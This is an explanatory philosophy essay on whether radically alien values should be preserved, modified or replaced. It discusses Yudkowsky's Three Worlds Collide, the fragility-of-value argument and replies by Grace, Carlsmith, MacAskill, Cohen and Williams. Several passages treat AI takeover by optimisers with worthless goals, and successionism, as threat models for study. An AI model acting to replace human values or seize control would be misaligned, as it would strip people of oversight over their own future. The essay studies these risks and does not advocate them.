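# Should values radically unlike human ones be preserved, changed, or allowed to replace ours?

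## The choice, and a story that sets it out

The ethics of alien values is the part of ethical theory that deals with minds whose basic aims are not human ones. Such minds might belong to another civilisation, to humanity's distant descendants, or to artificial systems that humans build. The practical problem is whether to leave their values alone, change them, or let them replace human ones. Whoever holds those values also has to decide what to do about ours.

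Values, as the word is used here, are what a mind cares about for its own sake and would use its power to bring about. Someone who wants money to buy a house, and the house to raise children, values the children but not, in this sense, the money. Alien values differ from human ones in their basic aims, not only in how to reach them. The beings that hold them need not come from another planet. According to a short entry on alien values at LessWrong, a discussion forum, no rule requires a mind to value life, liberty or happiness, and a mind might just as well spend all its time building heaps that each contain a prime number of stones. The range is wider still, according to the entry, for minds that did not evolve. The entry also gives the example of the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose only aim is to make paperclips.

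Most quarrels that look like clashes of values are shallower disagreements, often about facts. Two ministers fighting over rent control may both want the poor to have decent homes and disagree only about whether it provides them. Better evidence could end that fight. A rough test for a radical difference is whether both sides would still aim at different things if they knew every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes. Nobody can run this test, because real people never reach that state, and philosophers dispute how much disagreement would survive it. But it gives "radical" a definite meaning.

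### Three options and three settings

Preserving a set of values means leaving it in place or protecting it from erosion. Modifying values means deliberately changing the values of minds that already exist. Replacing values means that one set comes to steer the future in place of another, whether or not the holders of the old values die. Modification becomes replacement if someone changes the values of every member of a species so thoroughly that the old values no longer steer anything.

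That is possible because values and the minds that hold them can survive without each other. A people may survive even though the grandchildren stop caring about anything their grandparents lived for. A religious order may pursue its founders' aims for centuries after they die. In an intermediate case, people keep both their lives and their values but lose all power to act on those values, as prisoners do. So "the end of humanity" can mean that there are no more human beings, or that nothing human beings care about matters any longer, and a policy that prevents one of these may do nothing to prevent the other.

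The choice differs depending on whether the other values belong to aliens, descendants or artificial successors. When two civilisations meet, both sets of values already have living holders, and neither side made the other. Descendants do not exist yet. They will develop from present people by steps that nobody chose as a whole, though laws, schools and perhaps genetic engineering will affect what they care about. Somebody has to build artificial successors, meaning artificial minds that take over humanity's place in steering the future, and the builders are responsible for the result in a way that nobody is responsible for what an alien wants. Humans can ask an alien whether it agrees to a change, but they cannot ask a descendant who does not exist yet, and a builder could perhaps make an artificial mind that would agree to anything.

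### The Babyeaters and the Superhappies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a science-fiction novella in eight chapters, presents the choice through a single encounter. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, wrote it to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, the attempt to explain what moral words mean without assuming anything beyond the natural world.

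Yudkowsky sets the story in a future where artificial intelligence never worked, so artificial successors play no part. In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human research ship travels through a wormhole from the Huygens colony system to the debris of a nova and finds an alien ship already there. The aliens transmit a large share of their civilisation's records. A day later, the human crew understand enough of the records to be horrified.

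The aliens are crystalline creatures whose ancestors took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees. They raised their young in communal pens and could not grow enough food for all of them. Parents who put more young in the pen had more survivors, so no parent gained by having fewer. But the tribe did better if the adults ate most of the young and fed the rest well, so the adults punished any parent who hid a child or was lenient with its own. The rest of the species' morality, including honour, friendship and the good of the tribe, grew out of the emotions that enforced this rule. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children", and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy".

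The victims are closer to ten-year-olds than to infants. They have full-sized brains, they talk, and they protest and scream as the adults swallow them. A parent may spawn a hundred children, of whom one survives. The ship's engineer later works out that a swallowed child's brain resists digestion and takes about a month to fail, and that the child is probably in great pain during that time. The ship's pilot puts the yearly toll at ten times the adult population. The parents love their children, but they consider overcoming that love the holiest thing a person can do, and when they became able to prevent all births but one, they chose not to.

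Yudkowsky deliberately makes the Babyeaters, as the crew call them, neither stupid nor warlike. They have had no wars since they adopted the scientific method, although in their last war the scientists killed all the non-scientists. They also leave their ship unshielded in front of a stronger one.

Two exchanges between the species show the difference between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about aims. In the first, the Babyeaters send a long argument that humans ought to eat their own children, partly because heavy culling speeds up evolution and so helps a species survive. A crew member points out that humans already select among millions of sperm, and wonders whether the Babyeaters might accept some equivalent. The ship's expert on alien psychology replies that they were eating children millions of years before they had heard of evolution. The evolutionary argument was never their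 reason, so refuting it would change nothing. In the second exchange, the Babyeaters' figure for a physical constant is ten orders of magnitude larger than the humans' figure. The engineer settles the question by testing the Babyeaters' figure on the ship's own drive and finding that it is right. No experiment could settle whether humans ought to eat their children.

The crew immediately disagrees about what to do about the children. The pilot wants to raise an army and rescue them. Someone asks what happens when the rescued children grow up and want to eat their own. The pilot suggests altering the species' genes so that each parent bears only one child. The alien psychologist answers that such parents would loathe themselves and that killing them would be kinder, since the change would remove the practice but leave the value. The crew later proposes altering the children so that they never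 acquire the desire, sterilising the adults, and killing most of those who resist, while keeping enough of them in prison to preserve their culture for the children. The plan is grotesque, but it treats the survival of a people as separate from the survival of what they care about.

Then a third ship arrives. Its crew belong to a species whose genes and thoughts use the same chemistry, so sex, conversation and the sharing of feelings are one act. They have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves, and they feel the pain of others as their own. They name themselves after the values they believe they share with humans, and readers shorten this name to the Superhappies. Their technology is far more advanced than the humans', and they find human life unbearable to contemplate.

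Akon, who leads the human crew, protests that humans chose to keep their pain. The Superhappies' spokeswoman, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, answers that this choice matters less to her people's values than to his, and that human children never made it. A hurt child, she says, does not reflect on the meaning of pain and only wants it to stop. She is turning the humans' argument against the Babyeaters back on them, since Akon had told her a few minutes earlier that the Babyeater children do not share their parents' choice and are unwilling victims.

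The story also includes human descendants whose values have changed. The ship's Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and may not give orders, was born on Earth five hundred years earlier. He tells Akon that his generation nearly tried to overthrow the government when their children legalised rape. Akon thinks the old law was prudish and cannot imagine what the disaster was supposed to be. The Confessor still calls Akon's society the world the people of his own time wanted to create, and says that the young must be the ones to decide.

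### The bargain

The Superhappies propose to merge the aims of the three species until each finds the result acceptable, and to compensate everyone for what they give up.

| Species | Must give up | Would take on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children who are sentient; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | A new life cycle, in which the young flee, scream and voice simple objections but become self-aware only after the hunt |
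| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Bearing extra infants and eating most of them just before they become sentient; the Superhappies' way of sharing minds, which they offer as a gift |
| Superhappies | Some of the simplicity of their pleasures, provided that the total does not fall much | Bearing and eating extra infants on the same terms; art that humans enjoy; a sense of humour, though they will still not lie |

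Humans and Superhappies would eat infants as a concession to the Babyeaters' values. The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse the terms anyway and plan to impose them by force. They hope that humans will be more reasonable, but the human crew doubt that they can refuse. Akon correctly remarks that the Superhappies have offered humans more than humans were planning to offer the Babyeaters. Readers have argued ever since about whether this makes the bargain fair.

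In the terms above, the proposal would modify everybody. Whether it would also replace human values depends on how much of them would remain, and Akon wavers on this. He first says the Superhappies will turn humans into something less than human, then says it is not all that much less, since there will still be art, stories and love.

### Two endings

The physical constant's true value means that any ship with a medium-sized drive can make a star explode, which closes every starline leading to that star. Human physicists had discovered this long before and hidden it behind a false figure. The crew could destroy the star where the three ships have met. They would die, and the Superhappies could never reach humanity, but nobody could ever reach the Babyeaters either, and the eating would never stop. Akon asks whether the human race is worth that, then tells the Superhappies that he is inclined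 to accept. When the Superhappies learn that he has no alliance with the Babyeaters, they immediately destroy the Babyeater ship, which had fired on no one.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings from this point. He announced that the second would be the true ending only if a reader thought of it before he posted the first, and readers did.

In the "Normal Ending" the bargain goes ahead. A quarter of the ship's crew have killed themselves on learning the terms, and on Earth the government refuses to publish the suicide figures. Many parents have killed their children as well as themselves. The Superhappies keep their side of the deal, and their ships, once hideous, now look beautiful to humans. Akon reflects that the survivors will regret the children's deaths far more bitterly once they have moved closer to the Superhappy point of view, and that they will also regret not having eaten the bodies. His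 own grief will end when he no longer holds the values that make sense of it. He boards the ship, and in the last line he lives happily ever after, which is true by the standards he will then have.

In the "True Ending" the Confessor breaks his oath and stuns Akon, who was sane but would have kept his word. He has the ship return to Huygens, the only link between the meeting place and Earth and home to fifteen billion people. The crew then blow up its star. They give three hours and forty-one minutes' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. Eight hours would have been enough for everyone. The president of the Huygens Central Clearinghouse demands nine and threatens to destroy the ship, but her own Confessor stuns her. The crew die with the planet, the pilot shouting "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" at the end of their final report. The star at the meeting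 place still stands, so the Superhappies can reach the Babyeaters, and they rescue the children there.

In one ending, most human beings survive but give up a good part of what they cared about. In the other, fifteen billion people die so that the rest of humanity can keep its values intact.

### What the story can and cannot settle

Yudkowsky called *Three Worlds Collide* "widely popular and widely criticized", and a fair number of readers took the side he had not expected. In the discussion under the seventh chapter, he described the Superhappies as about as nice as aliens could be while still irrevocably opposed to human values, so nice that "some of my readers find themselves agreeing with their arguments". He wondered how that would turn out in real life. One reader told him that the modification, as written, did not seem bad enough to justify killing fifteen billion people.

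The story isolates a difference in aims. The three species agree about physics and probability, all have empathy and a sense of fairness, and all appear to argue in good faith, so the conflict cannot be blamed on ignorance, malice or a bad translation. Having three species is also more useful than having two, because humans stand to the Superhappies roughly as the Babyeaters stand to humans. Any principle that permits humans to rescue the Babyeater children by force must therefore be tested by asking whether it would also permit the Superhappies to use force on humans. Perhaps some principle permits only the first, since being eaten alive is much worse than a broken finger or a broken heart, but the reader has to state it.

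A novella cannot prove that either ending is right, because readers' reactions depend on details its author chose. A commenter under the final chapter objected that a skilled writer can change people's moral beliefs by selecting the dilemmas and their order, and so preferred philosophers' explicit arguments. Readers can also favor the same ending for different reasons. Someone who prefers the Normal Ending may think that losing pain is no loss, or that it is a terrible loss but still not worth fifteen billion lives. Someone who recoils from the bargain may object only to the clause about eating infants. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the fan wiki All The Tropes, complains that the story removes the usual reasons for dreading wireheading, the direct stimulation of pleasure in place of everything else. People expect wireheading to end friendship, invention and curiosity, but the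 Superhappies have friends, make new things, and came to the nova to see what was there. This weakens the story as a warning but may make it a better test, since a reader who still wants to refuse has to say exactly what would be lost.

There are six positions on this choice. One defence of human values is that they are many and fragile, so a future that drops even one of them could lose most of what makes it good. Another is that people have reason to protect human values because those values are their own, even if they are not the best. People who prize variety would preserve unfamiliar ways of life because they think a world of diverse good lives is better, other things equal, than a world of identical ones. Those who put preventing suffering first agree with the Superhappies on the central point, that minds may be changed if ending agony requires it. Successionists think humanity should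 accept, or even seek, replacement by a worthy artificial successor. Advocates of coexistence look for terms that would let holders of incompatible values share a universe without converting each other.

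## What would be lost if human values were lost

In *Value is Fragile*, an essay from the same year as his novella, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. A goal system is whatever determines the aims of a mind or civilisation. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals, so the claim leaves room for moral progress.

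Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like him, enjoy things he cannot imagine and live lives he could never understand. He expects such a future if things go right. If human values are not passed on, he expects something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips.

Yudkowsky does not lay the argument out in steps, and says it rests on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. It depends mainly on three premises. Human values have many parts that do not reduce to one simple principle. Some of these parts are so important that losing any one of them would leave the future worthless. And minds with other goals will not arrive at the missing parts by themselves. The argument also depends heavily on something Yudkowsky takes for granted, that whoever steers the future will do it very thoroughly.

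### Boredom, reality and consciousness

The easiest premise to accept is that human values have many parts, though hedonists, who think that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter for their own sake, would reject it. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* says that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest computer program that could produce them is long, so no short list of rules captures them. A separate LessWrong entry of the same title contrasts ethics with finding out what is true. A machine that correctly answers many different kinds of question has probably acquired a general skill and will get new kinds right too. If ethics has no simple core of this sort, a machine that behaves well in three situations may behave badly in a fourth.

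The premise that one loss can ruin everything is harder to defend, and Yudkowsky supports it with three thought experiments. In the first, he imagines a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds the best experience it can have and replays it until the end of time. Nobody in this future suffers from the repetition, because only a mind that wanted novelty would object to it. So nobody there would notice the loss, and a hedonist can reply that there is no loss, because an experience that was wonderful the first time is just as wonderful the billionth time.

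Next he removes contact with reality. This mind wants all the feelings that humans enjoy but does not care whether anything outside it matches them. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The case resembles Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they want to do things as well as feel that they have done them. But someone can refuse because life in the machine would lack something, without believing that it would be worthless.

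Finally, Yudkowsky imagines keeping every human value except the value placed on subjective experience. The result is an optimiser that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He says he does not know whether this is possible. If it is, it is his best example, because there would be nobody for whom things could go well or badly.

The other two examples are weaker. A universe of repeated or deluded bliss lacks things that many people care about, but calling it worthless is a strong claim, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on that claim. If such futures were much worse than the best ones but not worthless, people would still have a reason to protect human values, but they could accept losing some of them.

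### A phone number or a meal

The LessWrong Wiki compares human value to a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person 90% similar to their friend. A stew without carrots, however, is still most of a stew. The question is whether losing part of human value is more like getting a digit wrong or leaving out the carrots.

The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all remove some part of human values entirely, so they tell us little about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, she says, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose does not look like a typical face. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Systems that learn from many examples make different mistakes.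 By 2022, they could generate faces that almost always had the right features, and Grace suspects that they could learn values about as well.

How much value is lost depends heavily on the kind of error. Suppose two planners must each divide a fixed stock of resources between two goods, and an even split is best. One gives the second good nine tenths of its proper weight, and the other ignores it. The table shows the share of the best possible value that each planner loses.

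| How the goods combine | Second good slightly underweighted | Second good ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Added, with diminishing returns (√x + √y) | 0.1% | 29% |
| Multiplied (x × y) | 0.3% | 100% |

The slight error hardly matters in either case, which supports Grace's view. Ignoring a good entirely loses a lot of value even when the goods add up, because the planner has no reason to leave any resources for it. Comparing the result to a meal missing one ingredient therefore understates the loss if the planner moves that good's resources to the others. But ignoring one good destroys all the value, as one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, only if the goods multiply, and Yudkowsky gives no general argument that human values combine that way.

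The table leaves out another possible mistake, in which the planner gives a good its full weight but is slightly wrong about what it is. In his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, the value an AI created by following it would fall off rapidly as someone mutated it. The best formal support Carlsmith has found for this claim is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

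It works like this. Take the correct scale for ranking futures and a slightly wrong one. Among the futures that people ordinarily consider, the two scales mostly agree. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space of possible futures for whichever scores highest on the wrong scale. If the two scales are unrelated in that larger space, a top score on the wrong one tells you nothing about the score on the correct one. You should then expect the winning future to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter and energy is boring. (Someone who cares mainly about avoiding suffering might be quite content with it.)

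The argument is weakest at its "if". Carlsmith says that it is not airtight, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the two scales diverge. They do not diverge in the table, where the slightly wrong planner reaches its own optimum and still does almost perfectly. But the faces do not settle the matter in Grace's favour either, because producing a typical face is a different task from searching every possible image for the one that scores highest on a system's test for faces. The highest-scoring image may not look like a face. What a thorough optimiser does with imperfect values depends on which of these tasks its work resembles. Grace doubts that real systems will be that thorough, since perfect maximisation is computationally intractable and no actual agent achieves it.

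### Would other minds find the missing parts?

The fragility of human values would matter less if any intelligent mind eventually came to share them. Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would not share human boredom, which makes people want novelty for its own sake. A mind that kept repeating itself would never discover anything and would lose out to its rivals, but he argues that a mind could avoid this by wanting novelty only as a means. A mind looking for the best way to mine gold has reason to try new methods for as long as it expects to find a better one, and after that it does best to use the winning method forever. Natural selection gave humans a desire for novelty that continues even when novelty stops being useful.

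The hope that a superintelligent mind would notice that its goal was pointless and change it also depends on the mind having some standard other than the goal itself. If its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will find nothing wrong with the goal of making paperclips.

Yudkowsky argues that people who call his view provincial are still relying on human values. They say they would happily let the future go its own way, but the civilisations they imagine, of conscious beings who learn, choose freely and enjoy themselves, reflect what humans want. A paperclip maximizer does not want to appreciate alien minds. If the people who want a strange and wonderful future lose their influence over it, he argues, nothing else would bring one about.

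This argument is persuasive about paperclip maximizers but much less so about aliens. Yudkowsky's own fiction has aliens who inherited nothing from human morality but whose worlds still contain things worth having. The Babyeaters have honour and friendship, and the Superhappies have empathy and curiosity. The human crew care enough about the Babyeater children to consider going to war for them.

The objection does not depend on the novella, which is fiction and therefore not evidence about aliens. Most people think an octopus's life matters more than a paperclip, even though octopuses don't have human morals. Suppose humanity died out and octopuses evolved a civilisation with art and science. Anyone who says this future would be worthless because no humans were left to value it would also have to say whether a civilisation of chimpanzees or *Homo erectus* would be worthless, and where in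 our own ancestry the worth began.

Alien beings can matter because their lives go well or badly for them, even if they share none of our aims. They can also share some of our aims, which the objection treats as the same point. Evolution makes both fairly likely to some extent. Learning from reward and punishment is a simple mechanism, so many evolved minds probably have something like pleasure and pain. A desire for novelty seems less certain, and a sense of humour would be a coincidence. So the claim that only human inheritance can produce anything of worth is too strong for minds that evolved. It is more plausible for minds with some other origin, although artificial successors trained on human culture are a special case that needs separate discussion.

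### Other people as paperclip maximizers

Carlsmith's main worry is that the argument, if sound, also applies to other people. Two of Yudkowsky's three ruined futures are ones that some people would choose. Carlsmith has friends who would be satisfied with endlessly repeated bliss, or with good experiences inside a machine. If they still thought so after careful reflection, their ideal future would be worthless by Yudkowsky's standards, and they would be paperclip maximizers relative to him. Carlsmith also knows a few people who care much less about consciousness than Yudkowsky, though he calls that a fringe view.

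Carlsmith considers the reply that people would agree if they thought for long enough, and calls it a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans do share similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but extremal Goodhart, as stated, sets no limit on how small a difference in values can be fatal. His example is classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. The two groups think alike and read the same blogs, yet with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might empty it. Classical utilitarians could then split again over slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Selfishness makes the problem worse, since each person wants good things for themselves.

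The worry that small differences in values could ruin the future has no natural stopping point. A person's values change a little when they read a book or fall in love, so someone who took the worry seriously enough would not trust even their own later self with the future. Carlsmith does not think value is that fragile, and says that Yudkowsky does not either. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of people would make a far better future than paperclips. Anyone who agrees with him accepts that value can survive some differences, and must explain how large those differences can be. Grace makes a related point when she describes human values as a region rather than a single point. Even one person might end up in different parts of that region depending on how their reflection went. An alien or artificial mind whose values fell inside the region would be no worse, on average, than a human stranger.

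Carlsmith concludes that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining a single agent with total control. People with different values live together tolerably because they never have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. A commenter on his essay argued that if every powerful being with different values made a person's situation worse, ordinary population growth would be bad for that person, yet it is hard to believe that they would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. However, Carlsmith does not think that dividing power is enough, because a world shared among a paperclip maximizer, a staple maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer would have no dictator but would still be filled with office supplies.

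### Why human control may not be enough

Even if Yudkowsky is right that a good future needs human values, a future with human beings in charge might not be good. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, that such a future would probably fall far short of what was possible.

He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse ask readers to picture a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. On many moral views, this world could still contain a disastrous mistake. People might own conscious computer programs as property. Or they might give such programs full voting rights and lose control to them, which anyone who thinks human values have special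 importance would see as a catastrophe. Money, health and education improve people's lives whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or things like knowledge and friendship. But these theories of wellbeing recommend very different minds, which becomes another source of trouble once people can design new minds from scratch.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how one flaw could do so much damage by treating the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. With five factors drawn at random, the average future scores about 0.03, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. One low factor can ruin the score, as one wrong digit ruins a phone number, but this result comes from the decision to multiply the factors.

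*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which humans spread suffering wildlife across the universe. This objection is right and important. It also argues that MacAskill understates what the model implies, because with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth a vanishing fraction of a near-best one, which could make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving. But that depends on what counts as near-best. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure futures against the best feasible one, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of what might happen, and the value of that future also falls as the number of factors grows. With a hundred factors, the average future is still worth roughly a tenth as much.

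MacAskill then compares two ways of improving the future. One is to raise the chance of surviving this century, by which he means avoiding any event that leaves the future worth close to nothing, such as extinction or possibly a takeover by AI with worthless goals. The other is to raise the value of the future if we do survive, which he calls flourishing. He supposes that we have an 80% chance of survival and that, if we survive, the future would on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one.

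| | Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Perfect survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Perfect flourishing | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92 points |

If the risk to survival is 20% and a surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential value, raising that value to 100% would gain 36 times as much as removing the risk. Raising it to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a forum post about the series, MacAskill said that the 20% figure was illustrative and that his own estimate was a little lower.

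The arithmetic is sound, so the result depends on the inputs. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the series gives the underlying model, in which expected value is the chance of survival times the value of a surviving future. This requires that a future without survival be worth about zero, that nothing done now affect the odds of survival in later centuries, and that the average surviving future be better than nothing. If it were worse than nothing, raising the chance of survival would do harm.

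The result depends mostly on the 10% estimate, because perfecting flourishing gains more than perfecting survival only when flourishing starts further from its maximum. If a surviving future were valued at 90% instead, and the chance of survival stayed at 80%, perfecting survival would gain 18 points and perfecting flourishing only 8. The 10% estimate is also a strong claim, because MacAskill and Moorhouse define value by gambles. If a future is worth 10%, you should hope to exchange it for an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction. They allow that choosing the gamble might be wrong, but anyone who would not hope for it does not accept the 10% estimate.

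Some of the shortfall has causes other than missing values. On views where value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other views put a ceiling on value, but according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, many of these are just as hard to satisfy because they count good and bad things separately. On one natural version, a future loses at least half its potential value if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards bad things. A reader who thinks a happy solar system would be nearly as good as any possible future will not accept the 10% figure, however fragile human values are.

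The table also compares complete solutions and ignores how hard they are to reach. Forethought says that if the case for working on flourishing fails, it probably fails on this point. People already want to stay alive, but few worry about who should own distant galaxies. The critic also doubts that anyone can predict how present actions would affect such things.

Survival looks even less valuable if badly run worlds have both a higher risk of catastrophe and worse futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk and value then match MacAskill's 20% and 10%. But a world that somebody has just saved from catastrophe is 95% likely to be the badly run one, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9% on average.

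Forethought also estimates that the odds are perhaps about even that alien civilisations would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. To keep the calculation simple, it assumes that aliens would use the resources as valuably as we would. If so, human extinction would be a smaller loss than it seems. Yudkowsky's argument, however, implies that aliens would create almost nothing of worth with those resources.

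## Keeping human values because they are ours

Suppose that aliens would do something better with the universe than humans could. Yudkowsky's argument would then fail, but many people would still refuse to hand the universe over. Their reasons would be partial, meaning that they depend on a person's own ties, history or kind, whereas impartial reasons hold for anyone. For example, a mother who saves her own daughter from a fire before a stranger's does so because the girl is hers, not because she thinks her daughter is the better child.

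A defence of human values based on partiality towards what is ours doesn't have to show that those values are the best, or that other minds would produce nothing of worth. But people have also said "because it is ours" to defend many things that should have been abandoned.

### Cohen's conservatism

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He opposed the idea that things matter only for the amount of value they contain. That idea implies that swapping a good thing for a better one is always a gain and leaves nothing to regret.

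Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the bias with Michelangelo. Suppose he had carved his David from a material so rare that he could make an Eve only by destroying David and reusing the material. Everybody agrees that Eve would be even better, but Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should leave David alone.

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing. In particular valuing, people value it as the particular valuable thing it is, and anyone has a reason to keep it. In personal valuing, the reason comes from the thing's tie to the person. A bride may keep her wedding dress for life although it was never especially beautiful, and a finer dress could not replace it. Both kinds of valuing can apply at once. Cohen imagines a college that teaches only undergraduates and could teach them better if it also admitted doctoral students.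 An old professor objects that the members want to preserve what the college is, which is a personal reason, and that the college is a valuable social creation, which gives outsiders a reason to preserve it too.

The bias has limits. Cohen thought that justice always overrides it, and that a large enough improvement can override it as well, though people should still lament what they lose. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints Cohen's essay, expresses the second limit as a formula. Replace x with y only if

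y − x > Δ(x),

where x and y are the values that the two things have in themselves and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets for existing. If David is worth 100 and the extra weight is 20, an Eve worth 110 should not replace him, but an Eve worth 125 should.

Bader objects that Eve will also get extra value once she exists. After Michelangelo carves the Eve worth 110, her extra 20 brings her total to 130, which is more than David's 120. The conservative who opposed the swap beforehand must then be glad of it afterwards. The bias even prevents Michelangelo from correcting his mistake by replacing her with the Eve worth 125, because that would now gain only 15, less than the 20 she gets for existing. Bader thinks it would be more promising to say that existing things have a status that people must respect than to give them extra value. This seems right, since people who refuse to give up David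 do not seem to be adding up values.

If the same reasoning applies to values, a people converted to new values has as much reason to keep them as it once had to keep its old ones. Cohen's bias can justify resisting the Superhappies' bargain, but a century after the bargain took effect, it would justify keeping the results.

### Are values like statues?

Cohen applied his view to human nature. He said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, such as envy, even if genetic manipulation made that possible. He conjectured that this was partly because such traits belong to the "package" that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures we cherish. He thought people also have reason to preserve human beings as they are because "they are us".

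But Pugh and colleagues point out that only particular humans exist, not humanity in the abstract, and that future humans do not exist yet. A set of values is at least as abstract as humanity. Still, Cohen's examples include a college, which can outlive all its founders, and a people's values are more like a college than a statue. They exist because people hold, teach and argue about them, and they can come to an end. Particular valuing can therefore plausibly cover a living moral tradition, if the tradition is good.

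Personal valuing fits less well, because people do not usually cherish their values the way the bride cherishes her dress, because it is hers. Someone who values honesty cares about honesty itself, and would be puzzled to hear that the reason to keep caring about it is that the caring is theirs.

The comparison with a college also leaves room for a lot of change. Cohen wanted All Souls College in Oxford to keep its identity, without requiring it to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues observe that plumbing and computers have not threatened that identity, but that turning the chapel into a gym would, and so would a glass tower in the main quad, even if it were built gradually. They call harmless changes "organic" and admit that they cannot say precisely what makes a change organic. In *Three Worlds Collide*, Akon could not decide whether humanity would keep its identity after the bargain.

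Cruelty is as much a part of existing human values as kindness is. Cohen's principle protects only things that have value, so it does not protect cruelty directly. Preserving human values as a package might protect it, if nobody could remove cruelty without damaging the rest. But the Babyeaters could make the same argument for eating children, since their honour and friendship grew out of the same emotions as that practice.

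Pugh and colleagues, however, give the example of a husband who takes a drug to reduce his pathological envy because it is wrecking his marriage and he wants to keep the marriage. He changes one part of himself to conserve something better, and his wife is not disloyal if she hopes the drug works. Parents likewise love their children as they are and still try to improve them. So a bias towards existing good things will often favour getting rid of existing bad ones.

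Cohen's critics have offered other explanations of why people would keep David. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that historical significance can itself be a source of value, so even someone who judges acts only by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases. Pugh and colleagues similarly find that a statue of Eve carved last week would be much easier to give up for a better one. If history is what counts, humanity has more of it than a newly built mind but less than an alien civilisation ten million years old.

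Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to the pain people feel when they lose valuable things that have become part of their lives. That pain would give them a reason to resist ordinary losses, but it seems a weaker reason to resist a modification that removes the attachment along with its object, as the Superhappies' would.

### Williams's human prejudice

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, defended loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings are either important or unimportant. He thinks people who feel crushed by the size of the universe believe that humans have failed a test of cosmic significance, when no such test exists. Someone who favours human beings need not believe that they are more important in any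 absolute sense, only that they are "more important to us", which Williams finds unsurprising.

Critics reply that a preference without a reason is a prejudice. Williams answers that "it's a human being" already works as a reason. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are. The philosopher Peter Singer would base the special seriousness of killing on whether each individual has such features. Williams asks why those features should count when being human does not. Either they count because we prize them, which again relies on what matters to human beings, or they count because a world that contains them is simply better, which again relies on the cosmic point of view.

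At the end of the essay, Williams imagines visitors who are moderately good-looking, benevolent and reasonable. They have learned from long experience of running peaceful societies that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destructive, so they plan to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. This is modification, since they don't plan to kill anybody, and it closely resembles the Superhappies' offer without the eating of infants.

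Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. He thinks utilitarians will collaborate, and asks whether opponents of speciesism would want everyone to join the visitors on principle, even if humans could beat them. The resisters will appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams says we already use this ethical concept whenever we give humans special consideration because they are human. Nobody has had to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could make the same appeal on behalf of a different species.

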